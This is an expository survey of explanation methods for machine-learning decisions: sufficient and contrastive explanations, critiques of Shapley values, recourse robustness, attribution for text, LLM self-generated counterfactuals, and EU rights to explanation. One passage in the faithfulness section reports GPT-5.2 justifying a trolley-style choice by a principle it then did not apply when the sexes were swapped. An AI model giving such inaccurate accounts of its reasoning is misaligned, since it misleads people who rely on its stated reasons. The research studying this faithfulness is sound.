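Contrastive explanations are often easier to compute than sufficient ones. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) cites a result by Barceló and colleagues that the smallest contrastive explanation of a decision tree's output can be found in polynomial time, whereas finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard. To find the contrastive explanation, a program goes through the leaves with a different class and counts the features that would have to change to reach each one. Duality suggests why the sufficient set is harder to find. The smallest sufficient set is the smallest hitting set of all the contrastive explanations, and finding a smallest hitting set is an NP-hard problem. For neural networks, both tasks are at least NP-hard, and finding the sufficient set is again harder.

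Bassan and colleagues study the probabilistic versions, in which a set of features only has to preserve or alter the decision with a chosen probability. For a single decision, deleting features one at a time can then stop too early, because fixing an extra feature can lower that probability.

Deleting features one at a time provably does find a subset-minimal set when the probability of the same decision is averaged over all inputs, because agreement on more features never lowers that average. In the loan example, two random applicants who agree on whether they have a guarantor get the same decision with probability 13/16. If they also agree on income, the probability rises to 7/8.

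Global explanations can be easier to compute than explanations of single decisions. If the probabilities come from a fixed dataset and the model runs in polynomial time, an algorithm can find a subset-minimal global explanation, sufficient or contrastive, in polynomial time. For neural networks and tree ensembles, no polynomial-time algorithm can do the same for every individual decision unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This hardness result applies to probabilistic explanations, not to those with absolute guarantees.

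The difference in difficulty between explaining a model globally and explaining a single decision is even greater for the smallest possible sets. If the features are also independent, a simple greedy method finds a global contrastive explanation that is larger than the minimum by at most a factor that grows logarithmically with the number of cases in the dataset. A similar guarantee holds for global sufficient explanations, with an extra term that depends on the model. For a single decision, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP, even if the dataset contains only one case.

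These efficient algorithms are useful to a developer who wants to know which features a model relies on overall. They don't help the refused applicant, because a set of features that usually determines the bank's decisions may not determine the decision about her.

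## Where the three explanations contradict each other

With all eight possible applicants as references, the refused applicant's steady income has a share of +1/12 in the attribution, so it counts in her favour. Yet her income appears in none of her abductive or contrastive explanations. The bank would refuse her with or without it, and she never has to change it to get the loan. Both results follow from their definitions, so the dispute is about whether a number like +1/12 belongs in an explanation of her refusal.

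### The case against Shapley values

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that Shapley values can misrepresent which features matter to a decision. They call a feature irrelevant if no abductive explanation contains it, which by duality means that no contrastive explanation does either. In their view, a sound measure of importance should give a feature zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Shapley values can give an irrelevant feature a nonzero score and a relevant feature a score of zero.

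One of their small counterexamples is the formula (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x1 AND x3). To put it in lending terms, imagine a second bank that judges existing customers (x1) by their credit record (x2) and new customers by whether they have a guarantor (x3). With all eight inputs as references, two of its existing customers get these shares:

| Applicant | Decision | Abductive explanations | Customer | Record | Guarantor |
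|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,1) | refuse | {customer, record} | −1/4 | −3/8 | +1/8 |
| (1,1,1) | approve | {customer, record}, {record, guarantor} | 0 | +3/8 | +1/8 |

The bank ignores guarantors for existing customers, so the refused customer's guarantor is irrelevant, but it has a share of +1/8. The approved customer's status as an existing customer is relevant, because it would save her loan if her guarantor withdrew, but its share is 0. Learning that she is a customer raises the estimated output by 1/4 if one already knows about her clean record and lowers it by 1/4 if one already knows about her guarantor, and these two effects cancel.

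Huang and Marques-Silva checked how common this is across all 65,536 yes-or-no rules on four features. In 99.7% of the rules, an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero share for at least one input. In 61.7%, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one input, and in 11.9% a relevant feature gets zero.

These percentages overstate how often the problem occurs, because a rule is counted even if only one of its 16 inputs is bad. Of the roughly one million rule-input pairs, at most 10% have a wrong ranking and at most about 4% have a relevant feature with a share of zero. Most of the rules also look nothing like a trained model. In the same paper's tests on decision trees trained on six small public datasets, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for between 3% and 59% of inputs, depending on the dataset, and no relevant feature had a share of zero.

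Later papers extended the argument. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, prove that such rules exist for any number of features above two or three. *Explainability is NOT a Game* gives an example of a decision tree in which the feature with the largest share is irrelevant. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) finds the same faults in models whose features and classes have more than two values.

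### Three defences of the shares

A defender can reply that shares divide up a difference in average output and were never meant to measure sufficiency. Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this and accept that one might not mind if the two measures were incomparable. The reply is mathematically correct. The dummy axiom doesn't require a share of zero for the applicant's income, because learning the income raises the average output from 5/8 to 3/4 when nothing else is known. But software usually presents shares as each feature's importance for the prediction, and a reader who sees them in a bar chart will reasonably take a large bar to mean that the feature helped to settle the decision. The criticism is therefore a good argument against labelling the shares "importance", even if the numbers are correct.

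Another defence is that the result depends on the reference, which Huang and Marques-Silva assume throughout to be uniform over all inputs. If the first bank uses only its five kinds of approved applicant as references, income's share falls from 1/12 to 1/30. With only the two nearest approved inputs, (1,1,0) and (1,0,1), the share falls to 0.

The last result generalizes. For yes-or-no features, each contrastive explanation corresponds to one alternative input, in which exactly those features change. If all these alternatives serve as the references, Shapley's formula divides the credit for each one equally among its changed features, by the result of Albini and colleagues on maximally sparse alternatives. A feature therefore gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant, so the formula can meet the critics' requirement. For the second bank's approved customer, the shares become 1/4 for her status,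 1/2 for her record and 1/4 for her guarantor. However, this method requires a list of every contrastive explanation, and anyone who has that list may not need the shares.

The third defence is that steady income does matter to the refused applicant. Huang and Marques-Silva write that an irrelevant feature's value is "absolutely unimportant for either keeping or changing the prediction". The loan rule contradicts the part about changing the prediction. A clean record would get her the loan only while she has her income, which is why income is a supporting feature in that conjunctive counterfactual explanation. They prove only that a minimal set of changes never includes an irrelevant feature, so she could still need to keep her income for a change to work.

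Still, this doesn't justify +1/12. If she clears her record, she needs her income whatever the reference is, yet its share is 0 when the reference is the ideal customer (1,1,1). She also couldn't work out from +1/12 that she needs her income if she clears her record but not if she finds a guarantor.

### A repaired attribution

In 2024, Létoffé and colleagues, including Huang and Marques-Silva, proposed keeping Shapley's formula but replacing the quantity it divides among the features. In their 2026 overview of this work, they blame the use of the average output as that quantity. In one of their examples, a model returns 1 whenever its first feature is 1. Otherwise it returns 3/2 if the second feature is 1 and −1/2 if it is 0. For the input (1,1), the first feature alone guarantees the output of 1, but its Shapley share is 0, while the second feature's is 1/4. Fixing the first feature raises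 the average output from 3/4 to 1 if the second is not yet fixed, but lowers it from 5/4 to 1 if the second is already fixed, and these two changes cancel.

Their replacement gives a coalition the value 1 if its features are sufficient for the decision, and 0 if they aren't. A feature then earns credit only in those orders where its arrival completes a sufficient set. For the first bank, this gives:

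| Applicant | Income | Record | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused (1,0,0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Approved (1,1,1) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The scores in the second row improve on those from counting abductive explanations, which gave all three features 1/2 even though the guarantor alone is enough to determine the decision. The new scores are zero exactly for the irrelevant features, and they don't depend on which numbers label the classes.

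The scores are all positive or zero and always total 1, so they can't show whether a feature pushed the output up or down, or by how much. A set that nearly secures the decision has the same value as the empty set. This is true of having no guarantor, which on its own leads to refusal in three out of four cases.

Calculating the new scores exactly would also reveal which features are relevant. Huang and Marques-Silva pointed out in 2023 that determining relevance is NP-complete even for a class of Boolean circuits on which ordinary Shapley values are easy to compute, so they thought then that corrected scores were unlikely to be fast to compute. The nuSHAP software estimates the new scores from random orders of the features. For complex models, it checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, so a set passes if no sampled input contradicts it. This test is weak when there are many features.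 With 1,000 random inputs and 20 yes-or-no features, only about one input will match the instance on any given ten features, so many sets will pass that a solver would reject.

### Two correct explanations of one score

Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, don't think either side has the one true explanation. They wrote small sentiment models as explicit rules, so it is clear how each score arises. One model scores a review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0.

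A model gives a score of 0.9 to a review that calls a film both nice and very good. The minimal sufficient subset is "very" and "good". The Shapley shares, calculated by deleting words, are 0.42 for "good", 0.37 for "nice" and 0.12 for "very". "Nice" has about three times the share of "very", although it isn't in the sufficient subset. It had no effect on this score, but it would have kept the score at 0.7 if "good" had been missing. Camburu and colleagues describe the subset as pointwise, because it concerns this review in isolation, and the shares as an average over a neighbourhood of shortened reviews.

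They argue that people tend to overlook this difference because the two kinds of explanation often agree. For example, both pick out the same important words in a review that contains only one of the three phrases. Researchers have also tested both kinds of method on artificial data whose important features are known, which encourages the idea that both should find a single right answer.

Each kind of explanation misses different things about a model. Another model adds up the sentiment about a beer's appearance, smell and taste, and caps the total at 1. A review with an amazing appearance (+1), a good smell (+0.6) and a bad taste (−0.6) scores 1. The sufficient subset is "amazing" and "appearance", which doesn't show that the smell and taste scores cancelled out. The feature attributions include all three aspects, but "smell" gets 0.15 and "taste" only 0.03, although the model treats them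 alike.

Deleting words can also change what the remaining words refer to. A third model scores only the smell and attaches each sentiment word to the nearest aspect. The review says that the beer tastes horrible and has a peculiar smell. When "tastes" is deleted, "horrible" attaches to the smell, so it gets a share of −0.14, slightly larger in magnitude than the −0.13 for "peculiar". The model didn't use "horrible" to score the actual review, so the sufficient subset, "peculiar" and "smell", is clearly the better explanation here.

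The sufficient subsets in these examples are weaker than abductive explanations because they only have to preserve the score when the other words are deleted, not when those words are replaced with any others. If a review contains just "nice" and "good", then "nice" alone preserves the score of 0.7 when "good" is deleted. But it doesn't guarantee that score whatever the other words are, because they could include "very good".

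Camburu and colleagues suggest showing both explanations. Someone who sees that "nice" is sufficient and that "good" has a share of 0.3 can infer that the model uses "good" in general but didn't need it here. This works for their toy rules, but they leave it to future user studies to test whether people draw such inferences in practice.

### Advice that has to jump

One might want the same explanation both to point an applicant towards a better decision and to be similar for similar applicants. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no method can always do both.

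An explanation can be represented as a vector in the space of inputs, with one number per feature. This includes a counterfactual explanation, which is the vector from the instance to the alternative. Suppose each person can change her input by at most a distance δ. An explanation method is recourse sensitive if, whenever some input within that distance would achieve her goal, it gives a nonzero vector pointing exactly towards one such input. If no input within reach would achieve her goal, any vector is allowed. The method is robust if the vector varies continuously with the input, so that a tiny change in the input never makes it jump. For any δ and almost any goal that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the move, there is a continuous model for which no explanation method has both properties.

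One feature is enough to show the idea of the proof. Suppose the model's score is x², and a person wants to raise it by at least 1 by moving at most 2. At x = −1 she has to move left, because moving right takes her no further than +1, where the score is the same. At x = +1 she has to move right. Between −0.75 and +0.75 either direction works. The arrow is therefore negative at −1 and positive at +1, so if it changes continuously it must be zero somewhere in between. But zero is not allowed where she can reach her goal, and she can reach it from every point in between. For models with more features, the proof builds a similar conflict along a line through the input space.

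Fokkema and colleagues illustrate this with a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness, measured by a squared difference. The obvious advice is to darken a background that is slightly darker than the person and to lighten one that is slightly lighter. For a picture with no contrast, the gradient methods gave every pixel zero, SHAP gave every pixel almost the same tiny negative value, and one version of LIME gave every pixel the same large positive value, so none of them would have helped the user.

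An "or" in a lending rule is enough to cause the problem. Suppose a bank approves anyone with an income or savings of at least 50,000 euros, and applicants can change their finances by a distance of at most 12,000. Someone with an income of 49,000 and savings of 31,000 can get approved only by raising their income, while someone with the two amounts reversed can do so only by raising their savings. Somewhere between them the advice has to switch abruptly, because an applicant with 40,000 of each who raised both equally would have to move a distance of 14,100, which is more than the limit.

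If the bank required both amounts instead, there would be no jump. Fokkema and colleagues prove that when the approved region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the closest approved input always gives recourse and varies continuously with the original input. Linear models have convex approved regions, but few other models do.

Otherwise, no method can be continuous and also always offer recourse when it exists. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and Integrated Gradients are continuous, so they sometimes fail to offer recourse. Closest counterfactuals always offer it when it exists, so they sometimes change abruptly after a tiny change in the input. Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse first, which seems right for a refused applicant, because advice that works is more useful to her than advice that matches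 what a similar applicant receives. The abrupt changes occur only at inputs where two or more counterfactuals are equally close. Such inputs are rare in a mathematical sense, but many applicants may be near one.

They also suggest giving a set of options instead of a single arrow. The applicant with 40,000 of each would then get both income and savings as options, and so would the applicants most like her. An option would still drop off the list once it was out of reach, but the change would reflect a real difference between two applicants' situations instead of an arbitrary choice by the program. Another possibility is to explain the decision using more abstract features, in which the model is linear. The profile picture is a good candidate because "increase the contrast" is sound advice for every rejected picture, though a person would still have to decide how to do it.

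### How much the rankings differ

These arguments don't show how often explanations disagree on ordinary data. Mothilal and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP with two counterfactual searches, DiCE and the Wachter objective, on 200 test cases from each of three datasets about incomes and loans. A feature's necessity score is the share of requested counterfactuals that a search can find by changing that feature alone. Its sufficiency score is the drop in the search's success rate when the search can't change that feature.

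On German-Credit, which has 20 features, none of LIME's or SHAP's top three features had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Sufficiency was close to zero on both German-Credit and the income data. The exception was LendingClub, whose data include a loan grade that the company assigns. Changing the grade alone nearly always produced an alternative when the search had to find only one, but even the grade's sufficiency stayed below 20% with DiCE.

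Some necessity scores are low because the feature can take only a few values. The grade has seven levels, so changing it alone can give at most six different alternatives. If the search has to find eight, the score can't exceed 75%. For a yes-or-no feature, the limit would be 12.5%. Still, necessity usually rose with a feature's rank, so the rankings weren't meaningless.

Mothilal and colleagues also ranked features by how often the counterfactual searches changed them. LIME and SHAP agreed closely with each other on the two datasets with only eight features, and less well on German-Credit, where the correlation between DiCE's scores and those of LIME or SHAP was below 0.25 and sometimes negative. In 98% of the cases, DiCE's top two features were ones that LIME had ranked 13th and 18th. The Wachter search agreed even less with DiCE than with LIME and SHAP. DiCE's diversity term favors spreading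 changes over many features, so its ranking depends partly on how that term is set.

The methods disagreed even more about a model with more than 200 features that predicted whether a hospital would admit a patient. DiCE ranked triage information highest, while LIME put the patient's main complaint first and SHAP put demographic features first. An analyst who saw only the SHAP ranking might investigate possible discrimination, but might see no reason to if they had only the DiCE ranking.

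More recently, Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP's rankings with those from their repaired scores on 11 datasets. Their measure of overlap runs from 0 to 1 and depends mostly on the top few features. The average overlap was 0.84 for measurements of iris flowers, around 0.7 for an artificial logic problem, 0 for images of digits, and mostly below 0.55 for the rest. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the iris and logic datasets. The figures are also hard to compare across datasets, because two random rankings of an iris flower's four measurements will overlap far more than two random rankings of 784 pixels.

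### Errors and different questions

Some disagreements are errors. SHAP's software is supposed to approximate exact Shapley values, so any difference between the two is an approximation error and can't be explained by saying that they answer different questions. On the six small datasets, Huang and Marques-Silva found that SHAP put the features in exactly the right order for only 3.5% of 3,200 inputs. The order was often close to correct, though. For 70% of the inputs, at most eight pairs of features were in the wrong order, and ten features form 45 pairs. Likewise, a claim that a set of features guarantees a refusal is wrong if even one input with the same values for those features is approved.

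The disagreement over the applicant's income is different, because running the model could not show that either explanation was miscalculated. Most of the disagreement that Mothilal and colleagues measured is probably of this kind too, mixed with the effects of sampling and search settings. Their experiment can't separate this kind of disagreement from those effects, so it doesn't show how many of the rankings were wrong.

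The danger is that the applicant will use the answer to one question as the answer to the other. If she takes +1/12 to mean that her income brought her closer to approval, she will wonder why losing it would have made no difference. If she hears that her income is irrelevant, she may give up her job while she clears her record, and the bank will then refuse her again.

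## Explaining decisions about text and by language models

The loan rule has three features, which the bank and the applicant both know, but a sentence has no predefined list of features. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person might instead divide a sentence into phrases, and a long document into whole sentences. Text also lacks an obvious neutral value. An application without a guarantor is still an ordinary application, but removing a word from a sentence often leaves something nobody would write.

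### One sentence, three explanations

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its instructions to language models with the sentence "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience". Suppose a simple classifier calls a review negative if it contains "dull", or both "failed" and "engage", and positive otherwise. This is the loan rule with words as features, and "dull" corresponds to the guarantor.

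The smallest set of words that guarantees the negative label is "dull" alone. "Failed" and "engage" together also guarantee it, but neither does alone. This is easy to check for the simple rule, but a proof for a real language model would have to cover every replacement for the other words. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are about 6 × 10^44 ways to fill the other ten places, and some of them put "never" before "dull". A set that guarantees the label for all of them might have to include most of the sentence. Methods for text therefore usually test a set of words against only a few replacements, such as blanks.

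If the reference for the shares is a text with every word deleted, and a negative label counts as 1, then "dull" gets 2/3, "failed" and "engage" get 1/6 each, and the other words get 0. If a user joins "failed to engage" into one unit, that phrase and "dull" get 1/2 each. The phrase's share rises from 1/3 to 1/2, although neither the classifier nor the text has changed. If the whole sentence is one unit, it gets the full 1, which is correct but doesn't show which words mattered.

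A rewrite with a positive label has to change "dull" and at least one of "failed" and "engage". Two examples are "The movie was lively, predictable, and managed to engage the audience" and "The movie was lively, predictable, and failed to bore the audience", which each change two words. Misspelling "dull" as "dul" and "failed" as "faled" also makes the label positive, and the result is closer to the original if distance is counted in letters. This is useful to an engineer, who learns that the classifier recognizes only exact spellings, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know what was negative about the review.

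### Why deleted words mislead

Many attribution methods for text delete words and record how far the model's confidence falls. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) objects that people take the resulting importance scores to reflect what the model learned from its data. Text with words deleted can be unlike anything in training, and on such inputs the output also depends on the model's random initialization and on settings that the developer chose. The paper rejects the common objection that nobody can tell whether the model lost information or reacted to the strangeness of the text, because for a single trained model, removing the words plainly did cause the fall.

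One example is a classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. An attribution method replaces the word with a special mask token, so it compares the model's output for each word with its output for the mask alone. The mask never occurred in the training data, so the data did not determine that output. Two equally accurate models trained with different random seeds could therefore produce different attribution scores for "dull".

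Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words. They trained classifiers based on the language models BERT and RoBERTa to judge the sentiment of film reviews and to decide how two sentences are logically related. They then used each method to remove the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens, and measured accuracy as a sign of how well the models handled the altered text.

| Way of removing a word | What the model receives | Accuracy |
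|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The remaining words, closed up | Up to 4.7 points below hiding, for RoBERTa on sentiment |
| Mask token | A special token in the word's place | One of the two best |
| Hiding | The whole text, with the word excluded from the model's calculations | One of the two best |
| Zero vector | Zeros in place of the numbers that represent the word | Up to 10.5 points below the mask token, for BERT on sentiment |
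| Plausible words | Substitutes that a language model suggests, with the outputs averaged | Often more than 10 points below the best |

Plausible substitutes can carry evidence for the wrong class, so accuracy can fall even if the text resembles the model's training data. This may explain the last row, which is surprising because these substitutes produce the most natural text. The comparison is therefore more convincing for the four methods that leave a gap.

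Hase and colleagues prefer to solve this problem by changing the training. They add a second copy of each training text, with the same label but at least half of its tokens removed at random, so that the model learns how to treat gaps. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points on average but raised accuracy on texts with gaps by up to 22.9 points. The method of removing words then hardly mattered, and even plain deletion became acceptable. However, this remedy requires retraining the model, and the resulting explanations apply to the retrained model rather than the one already in use.

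Retraining also made sufficient sets of words harder to find. For texts of about ten tokens or fewer, a program can try every set. For longer ones, Hase and colleagues allowed each method about 1,000 runs of the model and measured how much the model's confidence fell when only 5% to 50% of the tokens remained. On the sentence pairs, keeping the words that LIME ranked highest lowered confidence by 20 points. The best of many random sets raised it by 1.5 points before retraining but lowered it by 15 points afterward. Many fragments had apparently looked sufficient only because the original model had never learned to handle gaps. The effect was small on the other datasets, so it doesn't discredit every such explanation.

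The best method was a local search that starts from ten random sets, changes each a little at a time, and keeps only the changes that help. No other method consistently beat random search, and LIME did worse than random search in nine of ten comparisons of sufficiency.

### Letting people choose the units

Because the choice of unit can affect the shares, *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets the user adjust the units. The tool first divides a text into words, sentences or paragraphs, and the user can then mark any phrase as a separate unit. The tool deletes different combinations of units, asks the language model for ten answers to each shortened text, and records the proportion that meet a test set by the user, such as containing the word "no". It then uses KernelSHAP to calculate one share per unit from these proportions.

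In one worked example, GPT-4o mini advises against sending a customer who doesn't eat raw meat to a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. When attribution is calculated for whole sentences, two sentences get the largest shares, but a developer can't tell which facts in them mattered. After the developer separates phrases such as "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish", the explanation shows that the facts needed for the right answer all contributed strongly.

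To check an explanation, CafGa deletes the units in order of their shares and plots how quickly the answer changes. It then does the reverse, adding the units to an empty text. In the restaurant example, the resulting score rose from 0.77 to 0.96 with the finer units. Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that this check is partly circular, because the tool uses deletion both to calculate the shares and to test them. Hase and colleagues' objection applies to both steps, and users of a commercial model can't retrain it to get around this. Deleting whole phrases at least breaks fewer sentences than deleting single words.

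Boyle and colleagues tested the tool in two stages. In the first, ten people, six of whom had worked with machine learning, each made explanations for five kinds of task, from judging the sentiment of a review to answering questions about a long article. On a seven-point scale, the experienced users rated the tool's ease of use at 5.0 and the novices at 3.0. Both groups found it helpful for understanding the model, rating it 5.8 and 6.3 respectively.

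In the second stage, four other people with machine-learning training compared the human-made explanations from the first stage with those of two methods that form their groups automatically, MExGen and PartitionSHAP. MExGen starts with large units and divides only the most important ones further. Each judge picked the most helpful explanation in each of ten sets of three. On average across the five kinds of task, they chose the human-made explanation 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. The human-made explanations had the largest advantage on questions that require combining several facts, where the judges chose them 75% of the time.

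There were only four judges, and they chose what seemed helpful. People may prefer units that match how they read a sentence, even if the model combines words differently. A user can also keep regrouping words until the shares match what she already believed. The deletion curves are meant to prevent this, so their circularity is a more serious problem.

### Asking a language model for its own counterfactual

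An LLM can also write the altered input itself, which researchers call a self-generated counterfactual explanation. The explanation is valid if the model gives the other answer when it receives the altered input in a new conversation, and minimal if no smaller change would produce that answer.

Testing whether a counterfactual is valid takes one more run of the model, but nobody can find the smallest edit to an ordinary text that would change the model's decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by writing small tables out as sentences. Models had to predict whether a person of a given age and education earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs. The researchers ran each of seven models on all of them,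 so they knew exactly where each model's answers changed.

When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave a valid one but changed far more than necessary. Although OpenAI's o3 gave a valid counterfactual every time, on house prices it overshot the smallest sufficient change by an average of 42% of the greatest possible distance. When asked to raise a predicted price above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time.

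When they asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. o3's validity fell to about 40%, although its valid alternatives were now within 1% to 2% of the closest possible. The table shows how often each model found a closest valid alternative when asked for one:

| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
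| Gemma 2 27B | 31.5% | 9.9% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 7.3% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 3.9% | 11.6% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 4.2% | 13.2% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20.7% | 9.5% | 9.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.1% | 11.2% | 10.3% |
| o3 | 26.2% | 23.9% | 17.5% |

More capable models did not do consistently better. The models seemed not to predict their own answers. In 30 reasoning transcripts, DeepSeek-R1 70B never explicitly considered how it would answer the altered question, and telling it to do so raised its validity only from 21% to 23%. Trouble with the distance measure can't fully explain the failures, because o3 picked the nearest of four inputs correctly in all 1,000 trials. An unstable decision boundary was not the cause either. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed alternatives failed under every wording.

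A search program can run the model on every candidate instead of relying on such predictions. On these tables, it would always find the closest alternative. The experiment is therefore evidence against trusting a model's unaided account, but not against counterfactual explanations of language models in general.

Kalyvas and colleagues asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families to make minimal changes to real film reviews and to sentences in a logic task. How often a model reversed its own label depended heavily on its size. On the reviews, the smallest Llama model did so in 3% of cases and the largest in 82%. In another condition, the model first listed the words responsible for its label and then changed only those. They measured the closeness of the edited text to the original as 1 minus the share of the text that the edit changed.

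| Model, on film reviews | Label reversed, plain request | Closeness | Label reversed, words listed first | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9% | 0.70 | 93.5% | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.4% | 0.88 | 89.4% | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 92.0% | 0.74 | 82.4% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 94.0% | 0.78 | 82.9% | 0.89 |

The trade-off between validity and minimality appears in the Qwen models, but the two Llama models improved on both. Across all the models and both tasks, listing the words first raised the share of reversed labels in 11 of 20 comparisons with the plain request, so the paper's claim that this lowers faithfulness is too general.

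These success rates are far above the 36% on the income task, although the models are no newer. This is probably because a model can easily change the verdict on a film review by replacing every unfavourable word with praise. Qwen2.5 72B changed more than a fifth of the text under the plain request. Changing an age from 31 to 34 gives no such clue about whether the answer will change. Kalyvas and colleagues don't claim that their edits are the smallest possible, so a high closeness score doesn't contradict the earlier result.

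Training can ease the trade-off between changing a model's label and keeping the edit small. In *MACRO* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes several edits of each text, and a program scores them for whether they change the model's label, how decisively, and how little they alter the text. Further training then makes edits like the best one more likely and edits like the worst one less likely. The texts were short passages in seven languages that the models sorted by topic. With this training, Qwen3-8B changed its label in 64% of cases instead of 50% on one dataset, and the edits stayed slightly closer in meaning to the original. On the other dataset, the rate rose from 61% to 70% with a small loss of similarity. When Wang and colleagues removed closeness from the score, the model changed more labels but rewrote far more text. Removing the reward for changing the label had the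 opposite effect, so the compromise still depends on how the score weights the two aims.

Models may be better at describing their reasons than at finding their own decision boundaries. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues had 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explain in ordinary prose their answers to questions about patients, employees and moral dilemmas. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a real case that differed in at most two features, with and without the explanation. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. In 5% to 15% of cases, however, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women and said that it would avoid taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were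 swapped. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also reports a benefit, but one whose size depends on how researchers construct the altered questions.

Researchers still disagree about whether a model has information about itself that outsiders lack. In the 2026 experiments by Mayne and colleagues, a model's own explanations helped predictors more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour or the other's. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. The two results could both be right, because the first concerns explanations that models give without special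 training and the second concerns trained predictions.

Such training can also change the behaviour the model is learning to describe. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) therefore tests whether a trained model's predictions match its own current answers better than they match the original model's answers, which were used as training examples.

### What can still be checked

To explain a decision by an LLM that writes free text, one must first define the decision, for example as whether the answer contains a certain claim. The answer may also vary between runs with the same input, so *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as conclusive. In practice, one checks whether there is a change in how often an answer occurs, instead of whether the decision changes.

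Karvonen and colleagues edit a model's input to see what changes its behaviour. Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. This is strong evidence that the names mattered but weaker evidence for any account of why, and the researchers don't treat their written explanations as established truth. They also discard edits that alter several things at once and behaviour that shifts for no apparent reason, so their method works best where there is a clear cause.

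As with anchors, the sufficiency of a set of words is tested by sampling replacements for the other words rather than proved, so the result holds only for the kind of replacement text that the program generates. For example, if none of the samples has "never" before "dull", the test won't show that adding it would have changed the label.

Shares from KernelSHAP still add up to the right total, but individual shares can be inaccurate. CafGa uses ten answers per shortened text, which gives a proportion near one half a typical error of about 0.16. Researchers also still have to choose the units and how to remove them.

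Anyone can check a rewrite for unnecessary changes, even though nobody can show that it is the closest. In an example by Kalyvas and colleagues, a model replaces "dull" with "engaging", "predictable" with "enjoyable" and "failed" with "managed". A program can undo these three changes in every combination, which takes six runs if the model's answers don't vary. Under the simple rule from the beginning of this section, the program would find that "predictable" could have stayed.

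Twenty changes have more than a million combinations, so a program would have to undo them one at a time, which can miss changes that need to be undone together. Suppose a model turns "a dull film with good music" into "a gripping film with not bad music". Undoing only one of the two changes to the music leaves "bad music" or "not good music", and the label may become negative again. Undoing both restores "good music", and the review stays positive.

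## What people without training take from each explanation

The refused loan applicant will probably learn of the decision from a letter or an app. The law in both the European Union and the United States gives her some right to an explanation, but it doesn't prescribe any of the three kinds. Researchers have studied whether each kind helps, but mostly by testing paid students and online workers who had no loan at stake.

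### What the lender must tell her

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. She went to the data protection authority, and the dispute reached the EU's highest court.

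The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. The right covers decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Its main purpose is to let people contest such a decision, so they have to be able to understand which of their data the company used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

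The judges added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the woman how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the remark only allows the Austrian court to accept one and doesn't oblige every lender to provide it. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had wanted the agency to disclose much more, including the formula, the value the woman received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The values per factor resemble a feature attribution, though they lack a reference input. If the agency claims that some of this is a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the woman may see.

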